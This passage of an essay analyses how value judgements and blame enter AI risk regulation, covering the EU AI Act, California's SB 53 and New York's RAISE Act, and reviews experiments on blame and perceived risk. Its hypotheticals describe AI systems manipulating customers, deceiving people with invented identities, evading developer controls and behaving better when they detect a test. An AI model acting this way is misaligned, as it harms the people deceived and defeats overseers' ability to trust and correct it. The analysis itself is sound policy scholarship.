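Kunreuther and Slovic are more convincing when they say that estimates of rare accidents depend on models, and that experts use judgement to build them. Coal deaths are counted, but the 1 in 100,000 chance for system B could come only from a model. There may be a correct figure, but nobody could check the estimate by waiting for the catastrophe. For frontier AI, agreeing on definitions would still leave the separate problem of weak evidence.

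The evidence also depends on a decision about how much testing to require. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The cheapest gives the model a lot of help, so failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but success is only weak evidence of danger. The most realistic test appears to be the most expensive. Mougan and colleagues say that choosing between the tests requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", because better measurement can't settle how much a company should spend to make an estimate more reliable.

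### One cause among many

Most harms have several causes, and Fischhoff notes that somebody must decide how to treat a technology's partial contribution. Suppose a criminal uses one AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and another to write an email that tricks a nurse into revealing her password. A fix for the flaw has been available for three months, but the hospital has not installed it. The attack shuts down the hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

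The attack would have failed if either model had been unavailable or if the hospital had installed the repair. Both models and the hospital's failure to install the repair were therefore necessary for the death. If three separate investigations each attributed the whole death to a different one of these causes, their reports would add up to three deaths when only one person died.

A regulator could avoid this by assigning each a third of the death, as a convention that keeps totals straight without implying fault. But the regulator could also assign most of the death to the hospital because it was careless, or all of it to the criminal because he meant to do harm. If the criminal is assigned all of it, the models would be counted as causing no deaths and would appear perfectly safe. The risk figure for the models would then depend on who was to blame for the attack.

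The same problem arises with fear. Fischhoff points out that worry can damage people's health even if the accident they fear never happens, and asks whether to hold a technology responsible for worry that experts consider unjustified. A regulator might leave out this harm because it thinks newspapers exaggerated the danger. But the worried people would still be suffering, so the regulator would be deciding who is to blame for it.

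To decide whether to restrict a model, the regulator can estimate how many people would die in future with the model and without it, instead of dividing up past deaths. This avoids most of the difficulty, but the regulator still has to make assumptions about how everyone else will behave. If it assumes that hospitals install every repair within a day, the hacking model will look almost harmless. That assumption is reasonable if hospitals really are that fast. But if they usually take three months, and the regulator assumes one day because that is what a responsible hospital would do, then blaming the hospitals has led it to leave out deaths that the model will help to cause.

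## Legal texts and evaluation rules: what counts as a dangerous AI system

Legislators regulating dangerous AI have to turn these choices into definitions. The European Union has done so in the AI Act, and California in its 2025 law SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some phrases in these laws describe facts an inspector could check, others require a value judgement, and a few come close to expressing blame.

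### The tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, which Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, set out:

- unacceptable risk: the Act bans certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring;
- high risk: providers (the companies that put a system on the market) must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible;
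- limited risk: companies mainly have to be open, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot;
- minimal risk: companies have no binding duties.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. These are stricter for models with "systemic risk". A model can be classed this way if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Most of the duties for high-risk AI have not taken effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027 for the uses on its high-risk list, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that a year later no authority had announced any action under them. Courts have therefore had little chance to settle what the disputed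 words mean.

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but inspectors can apply most of the bans without calculating either. Four provisions show what they have to judge instead.

| Provision | Facts to establish | Value judgements | Closest to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Whether the system changed what people decided | How much harm is "significant" | Whether the techniques were "purposefully" manipulative |
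| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Whether the system infers emotions | Which reasons count as medical or safety reasons | Nothing |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | Whether ordinary users can make them | How far safeguards must reduce the danger | Whether the safeguards were "reasonable", and what the user intended |
| Exemption from the high-risk tier | Whether the system profiles people | How much risk is "significant" | Nothing |

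### Bans that depend on purpose

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the copy of the Act that the Future of Life Institute publishes. The ban applies if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company can break the ban without intending to hurt anyone, as the Act's preamble confirms.

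The word "purposefully" is harder to apply without looking for intent. Suppose a company trains a shopping chatbot only to raise sales, and the chatbot learns to tell customers that it will be lonely if they leave. Some customers run up debts they can't pay. Nobody at the company planned the technique, so whether it was purposeful may depend on whether a chatbot can have purposes of its own.

The rule on emotion recognition also depends on purpose, but not on anyone's guilt. An office breaks the law if it uses software that infers fear from people's faces to find out which employees are nervous around their manager. A factory may use the same software to stop a machine when the operator panics, because the Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. A shop may use it on customers, since the ban covers only workplaces and education, but the software is then classified as high-risk.

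The software and its error rate are the same in all three places, but who benefits and how easily people can refuse are different. An employee can't easily avoid an employer's camera, and the legislators decided that this matters more than what a manager might learn from it, which is a value judgement about uses. An office manager who honestly thought the monitoring counted as a safety measure would still be breaking the ban.

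Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the high-risk tier, a provider can't avoid that tier with a disclaimer if customers will realistically use the system for something high-risk, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*. On that reading, a system's "intended purpose" depends less on the provider's state of mind than the term suggests, and is close to a forecast of how people will use the system.

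The Act also bans AI that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban has no exception for accurate predictions, so fear of errors can't be its only basis. Its effect resembles the presumption of harmlessness that Caruso applies to people who have done nothing yet. AI may still support a human assessment that someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts".

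The rules on live facial recognition do take blame into account, but only the suspect's, not that of whoever built the cameras. The police may use the technology in public places to look for missing people or to prevent an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find suspects, but only for listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Maximum sentences reflect guilt as well as harm, which is why murder carries a longer sentence than killing someone through carelessness, even though both cause a death.

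### The newest bans

Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the bans, forbids providers to sell a system intended for either purpose. It also forbids them to sell a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. People who use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, and the preamble excludes making it by accident.

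These bans are closer to being based on blame than anything else in the Act. The rule for users depends on intent, and the rule for general image generators resembles a negligence standard.

Legal definitions of a dangerous AI system don't follow the size of the risk. Suppose users of a popular image generator with good filters make 10 million attempts a year to produce illegal images, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Users of a small app without filters make only 200 attempts a year, but half of them succeed. The popular generator produces 1,000 illegal images a year and the small app produces 100. A ban on generators without adequate filters would apply only to the small app if regulators accepted the popular generator's filters as adequate.

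Breaking the rule for general image generators is not quite the same as being at fault, because the rule concerns the system's safeguards rather than the provider's state of mind. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If a contractor secretly disabled the filters before the launch, the provider would have a strong excuse, but the generator would still lack safeguards. The British "reasonably practicable" duty for nuclear plants works in much the same way.

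Guilt may matter more in setting the penalty. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their turnover, and the Act requires authorities to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they decide the amount. The provider with the dishonest contractor could therefore lose its product but pay a small fine.

### The high-risk list and its exemption

The high-risk list covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Under the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces in *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not pose "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Software that puts job applications into a standard format would probably be exempt, while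 software that ranks the applicants would not.

The provider makes this judgement itself, though it must write down its reasons and register the system. It therefore decides how much risk is significant, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if the provider could prove that the profiling harms nobody.

The European Commission may add uses to the list if their risk is at least as great as that of uses already on it. The Act gives it eleven criteria. Some are largely factual, such as how many people use a system, while others need value judgements, such as how much power a company has over the people affected. Whether a harm is easy to reverse sounds like a factual criterion, but it contains a value judgement, because the Act never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse. If a benefits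 office wrongly refuses someone a payment and corrects the mistake the next morning, any harm to that person's rights still counts as hard to reverse.

None of the eleven criteria concerns whether a developer behaved badly. Article 82 separates danger from fault even further. It lets the authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule in the Act but still presents a risk, and have it taken off the market if necessary. If the duties begin on schedule, Article 82 will be the clearest legal example of an AI restriction based on danger alone.

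Orwat and colleagues argue that the Act leaves its most important value judgements unfinished. Somebody still has to choose a definition of each right, combine different risks into one measure, weigh conflicting rights and decide how much risk is acceptable. Their examples include human dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good.

It can be difficult to decide whether software is fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the necessary qualification. Software that selects everyone with the qualification treats equally qualified people alike, but it selects men more often than women. Software that selects 50 of each would reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A provider can't determine which of these is discrimination by collecting better data.

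Companies and the bodies that write technical standards do much of this work. Orwat and colleagues worry that such choices lack democratic legitimacy and want further political debate about them. Some delegation is unavoidable, because a parliament can't settle every definition in advance. But the objection is convincing where a company both chooses how to measure harm and profits from a low score.

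### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 doesn't ban any model. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, so the definition of catastrophic risk determines what they have to look for. In the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

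- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Whether an incident harms more than 50 people is a question of fact, but the California legislature made a value judgement when it chose that number. A single incident that kills 51 people exceeds the threshold, while a thousand incidents that kill five people each do not. A serious injury counts as much as a death. Dividing the $1 billion threshold for property damage by 50 gives about $20 million for each death or injury, though nothing suggests that legislators meant to equate the two.

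"Foreseeable" comes from negligence law, where courts use it to help decide whether someone should have taken more care. Here it limits the dangers a developer has to plan for. "Materially contribute" leaves more room for blame, because most attacks have several causes. A court could decide whether a model's contribution to an attack was material by estimating how much less likely the attack would have been without it. It could also ask who was most at fault, which the word "materially" doesn't rule out.

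According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), one of the law's exclusions covers information that is already public. The definition therefore measures marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds. Its baseline is sensible because information available only from another general AI model doesn't count as public, so developers can't excuse a dangerous model by showing that an earlier one gives out the same information.

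The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the army used a model in a lawful operation that killed 60 people, the risk of those deaths would not count, but it might count if the operation was unlawful. The exclusion probably exists partly because a state has little constitutional power to regulate the federal government. Still, it makes the definition depend on whether someone had the right to cause the harm, which doesn't affect how dangerous the model is.

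### Conduct that would be a crime

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. A "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. One way a model could cause it was by acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The bill also forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

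Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports, and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The two states now define catastrophic risk the same way, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

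The explicit reference to intent, recklessness and gross negligence has therefore gone, but state of mind still matters because murder, extortion and theft all require a guilty one. For example, someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake hasn't stolen it.

Suppose an AI system that runs a hospital's oxygen supply shuts it off, and 60 patients die. A human who did this to free some beds would be a murderer, but one who did it after misreading a sensor would not. The clause about crimes in California's definition of catastrophic risk therefore seems to cover only deaths that the system causes in pursuit of a goal. A simple malfunction wouldn't fit the rest of the definition either, so the risk of one is not a catastrophic risk under California law, however likely it is and however many people it would kill.

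The sensible way to apply the clause is to compare the AI system with a competent adult who does the same thing for the same purpose. The clause can't require a court to find the AI system itself guilty. The law doesn't convict small children of murder, or adults who are too ill to understand what they are doing. If the human in the comparison had to share all the limitations of an AI system, he might never be guilty of anything, and the clause would then cover nothing.

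Such clauses therefore use criminal law to describe a type of event, without blaming the system or its developer, who may have taken every possible precaution. But they still reflect a judgement about which dangers matter, because they cover harms that would be wicked if a person caused them and leave out equally deadly accidents. Although New York's original wording referred to mental states, it might have left out fewer of these accidents because it included crimes of gross negligence. An operator who ignored an oxygen alarm for an hour, for example, might not be a murderer but could well be grossly negligent.

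A less noticeable clause in the original RAISE Act, about harm that another person inflicts with a model, came closer to blame. Such harm counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions test whether the developer should answer for what somebody else did, rather than how severe the harm is, since a terrorist's attack would be just as deadly if the developer could have done nothing to stop it.

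### Tendencies as a source of risk

SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The duty doesn't cover tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it applies only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer doesn't have to report a model's lie about a trivial bug, so the law treats deception as a warning sign rather than an offence.

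The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the same idea to many more tendencies. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The four main dangers it covers are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists possible sources of these dangers, including a model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and the circumstances of its use, such as the tools it can access.

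Many of the propensities on the list would be vices in a person, such as tendencies to deceive or manipulate, to show discriminatory bias, to seek power, to collude with other AI systems, and to act with "lawlessness", or without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The list also includes unreliable performance, which is not a vice.

A propensity is useful in a forecast because an ability alone doesn't show how often a model will use it. When nobody has asked the model to attack anything,

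expected successful attacks = number of tasks × propensity to attack × success rate.

Suppose a model performs 10 million tasks a year, attempts an attack in one task out of 100,000, and succeeds in 40% of its attempts. It would make 100 attempts a year, and 40 would succeed. Training that halved its propensity to attack would prevent as many successful attacks as halving its ability, and would leave the model as useful as before to a security team with permission to use it.

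Rare tendencies are hard to measure. If a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and the model attacks in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Over 10 million similar tasks, that would mean up to 30,000 attempted attacks. This figure assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the laboratory. The difficulty of measurement may be one reason the code requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities and makes propensities optional.

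### Moral words in a safety report

It is easy to use moral language when assessing a model's propensities. Suppose a laboratory is testing a model's hacking abilities, and the model invents a colleague to vouch for its work so that a stranger will install a program with a hidden flaw. The laboratory might call this serious dishonesty in its report.

That phrase refers to the model producing a false identity and using it to influence someone. "Dishonesty" both describes this behaviour and condemns it. "Serious" could refer to how much damage such behaviour might do or to how wrong it was, and an engineer who wanted only a forecast would need to know which.

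Suppose the laboratory then repeats the test many times, telling the model that the stranger is a real person who never agreed to take part, and the model attacks just as often. This result could bear on both blame and risk. A person who behaved this way after such a warning would lose his best excuse, that he thought it was only an exercise. A forecaster would conclude that warning the model about real victims is not an effective safeguard.

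A newer model might attack less often in tests but state more often that it was being tested. Good behaviour that depends on being watched would be a character flaw in a person, but it matters to a forecast because the lower attack rate may not carry over to situations where the model doesn't detect a test.

### Can an AI system be blameworthy?

On one view, saying that an AI system has a propensity to deceive is like saying that glass has a propensity to break. Both statements describe how often something will happen under certain conditions, and neither is a criticism. On this view, words like "dishonest" are convenient shorthand, and a regulator could replace them with rates.

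Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, disagree. They begin with two people who step on your foot: Abegail because someone pushed her, and Babila because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only Babila's conduct expresses something about her that deserves disapproval. Philosophers call this blameworthiness in the "attributability" sense. Blaming someone in this sense means judging her badly for what her conduct reveals and disapproving of it, but it doesn't imply that she deserves punishment.

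Altehenger and colleagues hold that conduct reveals an agent's quality of will, which depends on what she wants and what she is indifferent to. They describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow street and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They argue that some AI systems, existing or likely in the near future, can show the same lack of good will without having consciousness or emotions like ours. If they are right, the shopping chatbot that pretends to be lonely might be blameworthy in this sense even if nobody at the company is.

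*The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) is about whether it makes sense to blame AI systems. Altehenger and Menges consider only systems that have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them. They reject retribution as a reason for blame, because they don't think it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer and they doubt that blame could harm a system that feels nothing. But blame can also be a way to change future behaviour, protest against what happened, show commitment to a rule and start a conversation about it. They conclude that we have some reason to blame these systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

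One objection is that people could protest and state their rules even if the AI system weren't blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues accept that blame could be justified overall in such a case, but reply that it would still be unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny.

Altehenger and colleagues' view is useful to a regulator because an agent's aims help to predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose two AI models each leak patients' records in one task out of 1,000. The first misreads file names, and will probably stop leaking records if the hospital renames its files. The second leaks records because this helps it to finish sooner and it gives no weight to the patients. If the hospital blocks one route, this model may find another. Altehenger and colleagues would find a lack of good will only in the second model, and a regulator has good reason to fear that model more.

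Once the forecast includes this difference, disapproving of the model doesn't improve the forecast. If testing showed that the two models would leak equally often in every setting the hospital could create, a regulator concerned only with danger would have to treat them alike. A regulator that still restricted the uncaring model more severely would be acting on blame.

Asking whether a good excuse would change the decision is less helpful here. Suppose a saboteur had corrupted the uncaring model's training data. This would excuse the developer, and it might excuse the model from punishment if punishing a model made sense. But neither the disapproval nor the forecast would change, because the model would still give no weight to the patients, just as Babila would still be cruel if her parents had made her that way.

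A model's aims don't always match the danger it poses. A deceitful model on an isolated computer can do very little harm, while a medical model that has the right aims but miscalculates doses could kill hundreds of people. A regulator who ranked the two by character would restrict the less dangerous one.

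## Experiments: does blame change how large a risk looks?

A regulator can also act on blame without noticing, if its disapproval of a developer makes the developer's model look more dangerous. The anthropologist Mary Douglas thought something similar happens to whole societies. Every community faces more dangers than it can worry about, and in *Risk and Blame* (1992) she argued that it chooses to worry about some of them partly because they help it hold people responsible.

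Her best-known example is the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote that the Lele suffered from most of the usual tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on the misconduct of powerful people such as village elders. Douglas wanted to explain why a society fears some real dangers, such as lightning, much more than others, and she thought modern societies use the language of risk in much the same way.

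Psychologists have tested whether blaming someone for a danger makes it seem larger to individuals, though nobody can run such an experiment on whole societies. This effect is easy to confuse with other effects of blame. Suppose two developers each have an AI model with a 2% yearly chance of causing an attack on a hospital, and one developer cheats on its taxes. Someone who knows this might think worse of the tax cheat, and might want its model off the market first, while still putting both chances at 2%. Blame has distorted her estimate only if she puts the chance for the tax cheat's model higher, say at 3%.

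### The same danger for different reasons

American parents who leave a child alone for a few minutes often face harsh criticism and sometimes legal action, although children are much more likely to get hurt in car accidents. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) suspected that moral disapproval was part of the reason. In six studies, people read about a child whose mother was away for a short time and rated the danger to the child. The child's situation stayed the same, but in some versions an accident had kept the mother away, and in others she had gone to work, volunteer, relax or meet a lover.

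People saw more danger when they thought the reason for the absence was less acceptable. For one of the stories, a teaching blog from the publisher Macmillan gives average ratings of 5.47 out of 10 when the mother was away unintentionally and 8.28 when she was having an affair. Ratings were generally high, with an overall average of 6.99 and a most common answer of 10, according to the passages quoted in *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*.

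O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, tested the same idea on infections in a preregistered study of 841 Americans. In one story, a man called Joe gets stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. In one version he is hurrying to help an elderly neighbour whose air conditioning has failed in dangerous heat, and in another he is going to buy cocaine. Across six such stories, people rated the risk of infection higher when the reason was bad, even though the exposure was the same.

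The difference was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves a rating from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a separate set of stories, people also rated deliberate exposure as slightly riskier than accidental exposure. Ratings varied more with politics than with Joe's reasons. People who were one standard deviation more conservative gave ratings about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. O'Connor and colleagues point out that ratings were already very high, which may have left little room for blame to raise them.

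The later experiment found an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. The gap of almost three points out of ten in the study of children is large enough to change a decision, but the gap for infections would rarely matter unless the case was close. Anyone who cites only the study of children will probably overestimate how much blame usually affects how large a risk looks.

Disapproval also seems to raise estimates more than approval lowers them. *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (Relihan-Johnson, 2018), a thesis with three studies, found that people generally thought an act was riskier when the person doing it had bad intentions, but good intentions made little difference compared with ambiguous ones. O'Connor and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between good reasons and neutral ones.

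### Adding up the damage

Ratings out of ten are vague because a 7 has no fixed meaning. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, used a task with a right answer. People read about a town with a severe water shortage, then estimated the total of a series of costs that appeared quickly on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for ruined crops.

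The true total was $2,862. Moyer's Scientific American article on the research, *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, gives the average estimates. People who thought nobody had caused the shortage on purpose estimated $2,753, or 4% too low, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water estimated $5,120, or 79% too high.

This is the best evidence that blame can distort a factual estimate, although it concerns the size of a past harm, not the probability of a future one. The same error would still affect a risk calculation. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company does not have to buy a $1 million safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $600,000. If a court overestimated the damage by 79%, the expected loss would appear to be $1.07 million, and leaving out the safeguard would look negligent.

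Ames and Fiske also had people (80 of them, according to Scientific American) read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that some were told he had made the bad investment on purpose, so that employees would work harder for future profits. They thought the pay cut did more damage to employees and their families than people who read that it was a mistake. This may not be an error, because losing money to a boss who meant you to lose it could well hurt more than losing it to his bad luck. It is harder to explain the results for the sum on the screen this way.

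### Oil spills, nuclear power and dread

People also judge the same harm to be worse when humans cause it than when nature does. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found this in four experiments, reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, with outcomes such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill. Because the participants already knew how many birds had died, this is evidence about how bad an outcome seems, not about how large people think it is.

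Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute the result to the "affect heuristic", the habit of judging a danger by the feelings it produces. They also found that people judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks of each. Nobody in particular is to blame for nuclear power, so dislike seems able to affect a judgement without blame.

The psychologist Paul Slovic had been collecting evidence of this kind since the 1970s. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that laypeople judge a hazard's risk largely by how much they dread it, and also by how unfamiliar it is. Dread here includes whether the hazard could kill many people at once and whether anyone can control it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked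 it 20th. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths per year quite closely.

The experts and the League may have meant different things by "risk", so their disagreement does not show that the League was wrong. Giving extra weight to catastrophes, for example, is a defensible value judgement. Dread is also different from blame, since people can dread an earthquake without thinking that anyone is at fault.

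### What people want from AI

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews experiments in which people would accept automated cars only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. This is a standard for accepting the cars, and someone could hold it while knowing exactly how safe they are.

One explanation for this demand is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that drives as safely as the average person seems to them less safe than their own driving. They may well be wrong about their own driving, but this explanation doesn't involve blame or a mistake about the cars. Pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more from other people's mistakes, viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

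Experiments on whether people blame AI more than humans for the same harm have given mixed results. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, but also one in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision about farming. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each, in which people blamed AI systems and humans about equally.

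Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that who chose the harmful method matters a great deal. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. They gave each of about 160 people one of three versions and asked for ratings from 0 to 100.

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as a cause | User as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
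| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, people consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing. This is evidence against a general tendency to judge AI more harshly than humans.

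Participants also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party, which is closer to an estimate of risk. In the version where the user chose everything, people blamed the user far more than the AI, but their likelihood judgements for the two didn't differ significantly. At least in that case, people could blame one party more without thinking that removing it would have prevented more harm. In the other versions, people blamed the AI more and thought the losses less likely without it. But the hacking was the AI's idea in those versions, so this doesn't show that blame changed anyone's estimate.

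Blame placed on an AI system can also shift to others, including the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that ran the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

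In the last stage, the jurors learned how the percentages of fault they had assigned would translate into money. Few moved their verdict across a threshold that would change who had to pay, such as the 50% mark under a rule that gives victims nothing if they are half to blame. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or assumption about the facts, without mentioning the money. Douglas would probably have recognised this behaviour, but it was rare and concerned shares of fault, not the size of a danger.

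People seem to want AI punished. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this question. In experiments by Lima and others, people said they wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm, but doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. They thought it could at most reform the system, much as retraining does. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payment to a computer program that had cheated them, and later admitted that money means nothing to a computer.

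These results support Danaher's prediction that people will look for a culprit even when the only candidate is a machine. But people can want to punish a system and still estimate its danger correctly. None of these AI experiments varied a developer's conduct while keeping the danger of its model the same, and then asked how likely future harm was. A good test would show two groups the same safety results for the same model, tell only one group that the developer cheats on its taxes, and ask both to estimate the yearly chance of an attack on a hospital. Without such a test, the case that blame distorts estimates of AI risk depends on studies about children, viruses and water.

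### Evidence or prejudice?

Some of the apparent distortion may be reasonable, because bad behaviour can be evidence of danger. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe judgements of character as a way to predict how someone will behave in other situations. In their example, a chief executive asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness. People think he has a worse character than one who asks for a cash bonus, even though they don't think either request is wrong. A shareholder might sensibly worry about what else the first executive will spend money on.

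A regulator that uses a developer's lie about a safety test as evidence will find it hard to know how much to raise its estimate of the risk. Suppose that 10% of all developers release a model with a serious flaw, but 30% of those who have lied about a test do. A regulator that raises its estimate from 10% to 30% is using the lie correctly as evidence, but if it goes to 50%, it may be punishing the developer. Nobody has good figures like these for AI companies, so it would be hard to tell which of these a regulator was doing.

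This explanation could account for the infection study, since readers may suppose that someone who buys cocaine lives among people who take fewer precautions. O'Connor and colleagues accept this possibility, but add that people who disapprove of Joe might also invent such facts to justify their ratings.

The explanation is less convincing for the children left alone. Thomas and colleagues argue that children whose parents leave them deliberately are probably safer, because a mother who goes out on purpose can first make sure that the child is safe, while a mother who has an accident can't. People's ratings implied the opposite. The explanation could still account for part of the difference in ratings between a mother at work and a mother with her lover, if participants assume that the second is careless in other ways.

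This explanation is weakest for the water shortage, because a man's motive doesn't affect the total of a list of numbers. Someone who only partly remembered the numbers might guess high because sabotage usually does more damage than accidents, but that would be a weak justification for an error of 79%.

Relihan-Johnson describes another experiment in which people's factual beliefs changed without new evidence. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto had people read essays that argued for or against the death penalty on purely moral grounds. People who read that the death penalty was wrong became less confident that it deters crime than people who read that it was right.

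Alternatively, people may have used the question about the child's danger to express disapproval of the mother, because the form gave them no other place to do so. If that fully explained the effect, adding a separate question about the mother's conduct should have made it smaller. Thomas and colleagues expected this, but UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone* (2016) reports that the effect grew. The extra question may have made people think harder about the mother's morals.

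In a similar experiment, Ames and Fiske gave people separate spaces for the sum of the damage and for punitive damages, meaning extra money to punish the wrongdoer. People still gave too high a sum when the harm was intentional. Paying them for accuracy didn't remove the error either. People may be unknowingly confusing how much damage was done with how much to punish the wrongdoer, but a regulator who did that would still have a distorted estimate.

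In an experiment in *Moral contamination*, people judged how wrong it was to knock a child over and break the child's arm. They judged it much worse when it was done on purpose than by accident, but it made no difference whether the person was already known to be bad. This suggests that people don't simply think the worst of everything a bad person does. The experiment measured blame, so it doesn't contradict the studies of estimated danger.

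### Would a trained assessor do better?

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes reading invented stories and had no data. A professional risk assessor has test results, weeks to study them and colleagues who check the work, so blame should affect the assessor's estimate less. But an assessor may also have dealt with the same company for years and have good reasons to dislike it. These experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

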